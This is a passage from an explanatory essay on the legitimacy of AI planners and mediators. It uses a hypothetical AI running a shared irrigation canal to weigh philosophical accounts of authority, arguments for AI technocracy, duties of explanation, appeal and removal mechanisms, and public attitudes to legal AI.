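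The sellers also have no reason to join a mediator that charges 2, since they can get the same result by competing and would get 16 from a cartel. Voluntary membership is therefore least likely to protect outsiders when insiders profit from excluding them. Outsiders can still be protected if the insiders benefit too, or if somebody can compel the insiders. For example, a city could require the navigation app to count noise on the ring road.

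Another option is to limit what participants may agree on or share. Sellers might be free to set common safety standards but not to exchange private price data. Keppo and colleagues' results give this some support, with a drop from 22% to 7% when one of their agents had less data. But buyers need to see prices to compare them, so a rule can't hide every price from sellers. A firm could also tell its agents not to collude, and Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to such instructions. Since harmless-looking wording and technical settings also affect prices, a regulator would still have to test the whole system in a market with other sellers.

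Regulators can act without the sellers' consent. According to Popular Information, a newsletter, San Francisco banned the sale and use of algorithms for setting rents in 2024, with fines of $1,000 per violation, and Philadelphia passed a similar law. A ban is easier to enforce than a rule about what a program has learned, but it removes the lower rents that Calder-Wang and Kim found in downturns. A narrower law could forbid landlords from pooling private data but let each one use software on its own data.

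Regulators also have to recognise cooperation that might help outsiders. In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from competition law so they could slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If each company would prefer to slow down but fears that its rivals won't, they face a social dilemma, and solving it could protect people who have no say in what the companies build. The same agreement could protect the companies from new competitors, which is what "moat-digging" means. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity. A limited exemption could reduce the risk by allowing agreements on safety tests and development limits, but not on prices or customers. Publishing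 each agreement before it took effect would give customers and smaller rivals a chance to object.

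## When a planner or mediator has legitimate authority

Legitimacy is the moral standing to make or shape decisions for others. A city that bans rent-setting software can claim it because an elected council passed the law, but a planner that sets tolls or divides a shared pool may have no similar basis for its authority. Even if the planner is honest, fair and good for everyone it affects, people can still question its right to decide.

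Suppose 60 farms share an irrigation canal. For decades, each farm has opened its gate on a fixed day. Then the company that maintains the canal fits motorised gates and puts an AI in charge of them. The AI forecasts the weather, measures the soil and decides how much water each farm gets. After two seasons, every farm's harvest has grown by 5% to 30%. The company never asked the farmers, because it regarded the change as maintenance.

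### Belief and moral standing

The company surveys the farmers, and 54 of the 60 call the system legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber used the word in this descriptive sense, considering a regime legitimate if the people under it believed in its authority. He thought such belief made a social order more stable than habit or self-interest could. In the normative sense, a regime is legitimate only if its power is justified, whatever people believe.

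Surveys and approval ratings measure whether people believe an authority is legitimate, not whether it is. If the AI secretly gives extra water to a farm that the company's director owns, farmers who don't know this may still approve of it, but their approval doesn't make the arrangement right. An elected water board that shares out water fairly during a drought may be very unpopular and still have the right to do so. Approval also isn't the same as permission. Someone may be delighted that a neighbour repainted their fence while they were out, but they never agreed to it. For the same reasons, participants' trust in a facilitator doesn't show that the facilitator has any right to guide them.

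The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. By that standard, the farmers' ideas about fair sharing matter more than their rating of the AI. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that opaque systems threaten both kinds of legitimacy because people can't understand or evaluate the reasons for decisions.

Some philosophers also separate the right to enforce a decision from the power to create a duty to obey it. According to Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority*, David Estlund calls the first "legitimacy" and the second "authority". The company mainly needs the right to enforce its decisions if the AI works the gates itself. If the AI instead sends out a schedule and relies on farmers to open and close their own gates, the company also needs the power to give them a duty to follow it.

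### What could give the AI authority

Joseph Raz treated authority as a service. In his view, someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by relying on your own judgement. Nadia, one of the farmers, has reasons to grow a good crop, save water for August and leave enough for the farms downstream. If she does better at all this by following the AI's schedule, it has authority over her watering, and she should let the schedule replace her own hunches, not just weigh it alongside them. Her neighbour Tom may know more about his sandy field than the sensors show, in which case the AI has no such authority over him.

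Raz added further conditions. *The Service Conception* describes one: acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. This may be true of litres per week, but not of whether Nadia should give up farming. Another condition, which Placani (2021) criticises, is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. If the farmers cannot check the AI's results, it fails this condition however good its schedules are.

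John Locke held that political authority depends on consent, so the AI would have authority only over farmers who had agreed to it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, raises two problems with consent to online platforms that also apply to the canal. First, one person's consent can leave others worse off, as when water sent to one farm doesn't reach the next, and nobody can consent on someone else's behalf. Second, consent requires a reasonable alternative, which a farmer with no other water doesn't have. The AI meets the participation constraint, since every farm does better with it than without it. That gives the farmers a reason to agree, but it doesn't show that they did.

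Others base authority on democratic procedure. Thomas Christiano notes that people disagree about what is fair and tend to be biased towards their own interests. He argues that an equal vote treats them as equals in a way they can all see, and that anyone who defies the result puts their own judgement above everybody else's. Estlund thinks equality can't be the whole explanation, because drawing lots treats people equally too. He argues that democratic decisions bind people because the process tends to do better than chance and because people with any reasonable point of view can accept it. Rule by experts fails the second condition, since reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

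Philip Pettit objects to domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The farmers depend on the company in a similar way, since it could change the AI's goal tomorrow. In Pettit's view, even a state that imposes a just order is illegitimate unless its citizens share control over how it does so. By that standard, good harvests alone wouldn't make the AI legitimate.

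These views disagree most clearly about an AI that helps everyone without permission. They also disagree about one that has permission but works badly:

| | Every farm gains, but nobody authorised the AI | A fair vote adopted the AI, but harvests fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Raz** | Authority over farmers who do better by following it and can know this | Little or no authority over farmers who would do better by their own judgement |
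| **Consent** | No authority | Authority over those who agreed, until they withdraw |
| **Christiano** | No authority | Authority, as long as it respects everyone's basic rights |
| **Estlund** | No authority | Authority, if the voting process generally makes good decisions |
| **Pettit** | Domination by the company | Legitimate if the farmers still share control of it |

Only Raz's view gives the unauthorised AI authority because its results are good. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz objects that Raz's test is a poor guide to legitimate government because a sufficiently rational and expert dictator would pass it. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as a stronger objection than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order.

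The canal example raises another difficulty. Suppose the AI's better timing saves 100 units of water a week. Upstream farms could get 90 of them and downstream farms 10, or the other way round. Everyone gains either way, so mutual gain can't justify one division over the other. Raz could reply that the farmers need some reasonable settlement, and that the AI serves them by providing one. But an elected board could also provide one, and would give the farmers a say in it.

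### Judging a system by its results

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues for giving AI power over policy on three premises:

1. Politics should first settle a society's basic values, then judge policies by them.
2. Society should adopt the policies that do best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies in some complex areas.

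Sætra didn't think the AI of 2020 was good enough, so he tests the argument with an imaginary "magical decision box". People give the box goals and limits, and it returns policies that clearly outperform those of human experts, though nobody can work out how it produces them.

Sætra answers critics mostly by comparing government by AI with existing governments. Few people take much part in politics today, and politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. If AI made government more efficient and left the rest of political life as it was, Sætra would count that as a Pareto improvement. More people might also get involved, because debates about values are easier to join than debates about technical policy. One of Sætra's examples is WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a food-donation service. The service became more efficient, and people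 saw its results as fairer.

The argument is strongest when going without the AI would hurt someone. If a farm would go bankrupt under the old rota, anyone who wants to switch the AI off because nobody voted for it has to explain why that farmer should bear that loss. But the company could leave the AI running and hold a vote next week. Lazar accepts that a good enough result can justify objectionable means, but only if less objectionable means wouldn't achieve something comparable.

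Sætra's defence doesn't cover the company's AI. It requires people to control society's goals, a human council to oversee the system, and a backup in case it fails. Goals are hard to separate from technical decisions. Whether a good harvest means more tonnes or more income is a question of values, as is how much risk of an empty reservoir to accept. Sætra agrees that technical issues are also political, and that putting an AI in power partly puts its makers in power. Sætra argues that no particular group would have a reason to object to rule by an AI with no human maker. The farmers have a reason to object to the company's AI, because the company may profit from its decisions.

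A University of Oslo page on Sætra's work suggests that people who value democracy may need stronger arguments for it, and warns against careless talk of "democratic" AI. The warning applies to the planner that Koster and colleagues trained on players' votes. Those votes showed which rules people preferred in a game with coins, but they didn't give the planner a right to govern anyone.

### Why explanations matter

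Lazar asks what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. Good results settle only the first question. Using power properly means following clear, public rules, staying within set limits, and letting people challenge decisions and replace whoever makes them. The right to use power to govern people comes from democratic authorisation.

From this, Lazar derives a "publicity requirement": members of a community must be able to find out whether the power over them is legitimate. Suppose a town secretly picks 100 litter wardens at random and keeps no record, and one of them orders you to pick up some litter. The warden can't show that anyone appointed them, so Lazar argues that the order gives you no reason to obey and that the town has failed to give the warden authority.

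This may go too far. If the farmers held a fair vote to adopt the AI and a fire then destroyed the records, it would be odd to conclude that the AI had lost its authority. Records may be evidence of authority rather than part of it. Lazar's practical conclusion holds either way, because farmers can't hold the company to its limits if they can't tell whether it is staying within them.

Lazar wants explanations from which a reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules a system applied, what data it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the decision, and who was responsible. This doesn't require anyone to understand a neural network's inner workings. The Australian government's "Robodebt" system shows why such explanations matter. It sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits, based on their income averaged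 over time. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $500 a week all year, including the weeks when they were out of work and entitled to benefits. Once a court case revealed this rule, people could see that the government had no right to use it.

People often object that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose the more effective of two treatments even if nobody understood how it worked. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. The canal is partly similar, because the farmers could compare harvests under the AI and the rota. But they can't use a trial to determine what a fair share is, and the company's interests may differ from theirs.

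Lazar also thinks a community governs itself less if it doesn't know the reasons for its decisions, even when they turn out well, just as a person who follows a lucky horoscope is less self-determining than one who understands their choices. *Public Conception of Political Authority* similarly distinguishes acting "for us" from acting "in our name". The company's AI may act for the farmers, but it can't act in their name unless its rules reflect their point of view.

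### Language models in democratic decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They think such models can help people inform themselves and hold leaders to account, but should not be used to make formal decisions. They argue that some parts of democracy, such as taking part and being heard, are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the result is the same. They also argue that people who disagree deeply need fair and transparent procedures that the losers can accept.

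Suppose the farmers meet to decide the AI's goal. A language model could summarise reports on the reservoir or help a nervous farmer prepare a speech. Anyone can recount 60 paper ballots, but if the model predicted how absent farmers would vote and counted its predictions as votes, a losing farmer would have no good way to check the result.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that a language model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of its output. They reply that people can inspect the Habermas Machine's counting rule and change it, for example to give a minority more weight. This is an advantage, but it answers only part of the objection, because a fair count can't correct wrong predictions.

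Human clerks also draft proposals, and nobody thinks they make the law, because an assembly still has to vote. That is a good defence of using a model to draft proposals, as long as the assembly might reject them. If the assembly passes every draft unread, the model is in effect making the decisions.

### Simple rules and learned rules

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues raised a possible trade-off between how well a learned institution performs and how easily people can inspect its rules. But in the shared-pool and network games, short rules that researchers wrote to imitate the planners did about as well as the planners themselves, though a retrained shared-pool planner later earned more. The AI Economist's odd tax rates give less reason to think that simple rules would do as well.

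Since those short rules came from studying trained planners, a complex system can be useful even if it is never used to govern anyone. The company could run its AI as a trial and look for a short rule that approximates its decisions. For example, each farm might get water in proportion to its planted area, with half as much after a week of heavy rain. If the AI raises harvests by 15% and the rule by 13%, many farmers would probably give up the extra 2 points for something they can check with a rain gauge. If the rule adds only 3%, they might prefer the AI. The farmers should make the choice, since they bear the consequences either way.

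This simple rule also ignores Tom's sandy soil and gives everyone a reason to plant more land to get more water. Lazar accepts that publishing the details of a system can help people exploit it. In such cases, the designer can explain them privately to the community's representatives.

### Explanation, appeal, revision and removal

The farmers' control depends on practical arrangements, whether they keep the AI or replace it with a rule. The company could explain the AI's decisions by publishing its goal, the data it uses and who approved each change. Each farm could also get a weekly note with its share, the main reasons for it and what would have changed it. Tom might read that he got 14 units and would have got 17 if his soil had been 10% drier. An inspector could test the AI by swapping the owners' names on two similar farms and checking whether the farms' shares changed.

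In July, farmers who appeal need an answer within days, before their crops die. The people who hear the appeal should be independent of the company and able to change the result. They also need water to give, because if the AI hands out all 1,000 units each week, they can help Tom only by taking water from someone else. Holding back 30 units would let them grant a few appeals, though every farm would start with slightly less.

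Revising a rule with everyone's involvement can be very slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how the United States took 20 years to change its system for allocating kidneys to transplant patients. The old system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, and critics asked whether it was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. An AI can change its policy every week, so the farmers would do better to vote on its goal and limits, let it adjust the schedule within those limits, and require another vote to change the goal.

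The farmers can remove the AI only if they have another way to run the canal. After ten years of motorised gates, nobody may remember how to run the rota, and the company may own all the soil data. The farmers could keep the gates' hand cranks, run the canal by hand for a week each year and include a right to the data in the contract. They could also make the AI's authority expire every three years unless they renew it. Sætra wants a backup partly because machine learning systems can fail when circumstances change suddenly, as many did when Covid-19 disrupted normal behaviour.

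All this costs money. Few farmers can inspect an AI, which is why Sætra considers public education essential. The farmers could also share an inspector with other towns. Lazar's standards are strictest where the stakes are high and power is used to govern people, so a planner that divides coins in a game needs far fewer safeguards than one that controls a farm's only water.

### What people accept

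Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025, with quotas to match the population's age, gender and education. Participants read a story about a landlord and tenant who each consult an AI about their dispute and then go to court, where another AI mediates without a human judge. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits of AI mediation outweighed the risks. The average was 3.28, just above the midpoint, but opinions varied widely (standard deviation 1.15).

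People most often mentioned the risk that the AI would make mistakes, followed by the lack of a human element. The main benefits they saw were savings in time and money, while fewer expected more neutral decisions. One participant was happy for AI to help with settlements out of court but wrote that in court "it is ultimately the judge who must decide". People who thought AI was generally fair were more willing to accept the risks. Their opinion of the German legal system's fairness made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that people turn to AI because they distrust the courts. Together, the factors Kieslich and colleagues measured explained only about 11% of the variation in people's ratings.

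Kieslich and colleagues conclude that legal AI should be available alongside existing services, not replace them. That is sensible advice for such a divided public, and it would keep people's outside options open. But the story was fictional, and the researchers counted both binding decisions and recommendations as mediation, though people might judge the two very differently. The ratings also measure what people would accept, which is legitimacy only in Weber's sense.

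Public bodies have used related tools to get advice. In 2015, Taiwan's government consulted the public about ride-hailing services such as Uber through a process called vTaiwan. It used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, and software groups the participants by opinion and identifies points of agreement. In 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, also used Polis to ask residents about the future of the Bowling Green area, and Google's language models summarised the results. In both places, officials kept the power to decide, so voters could still hold them responsible for how they used the advice.
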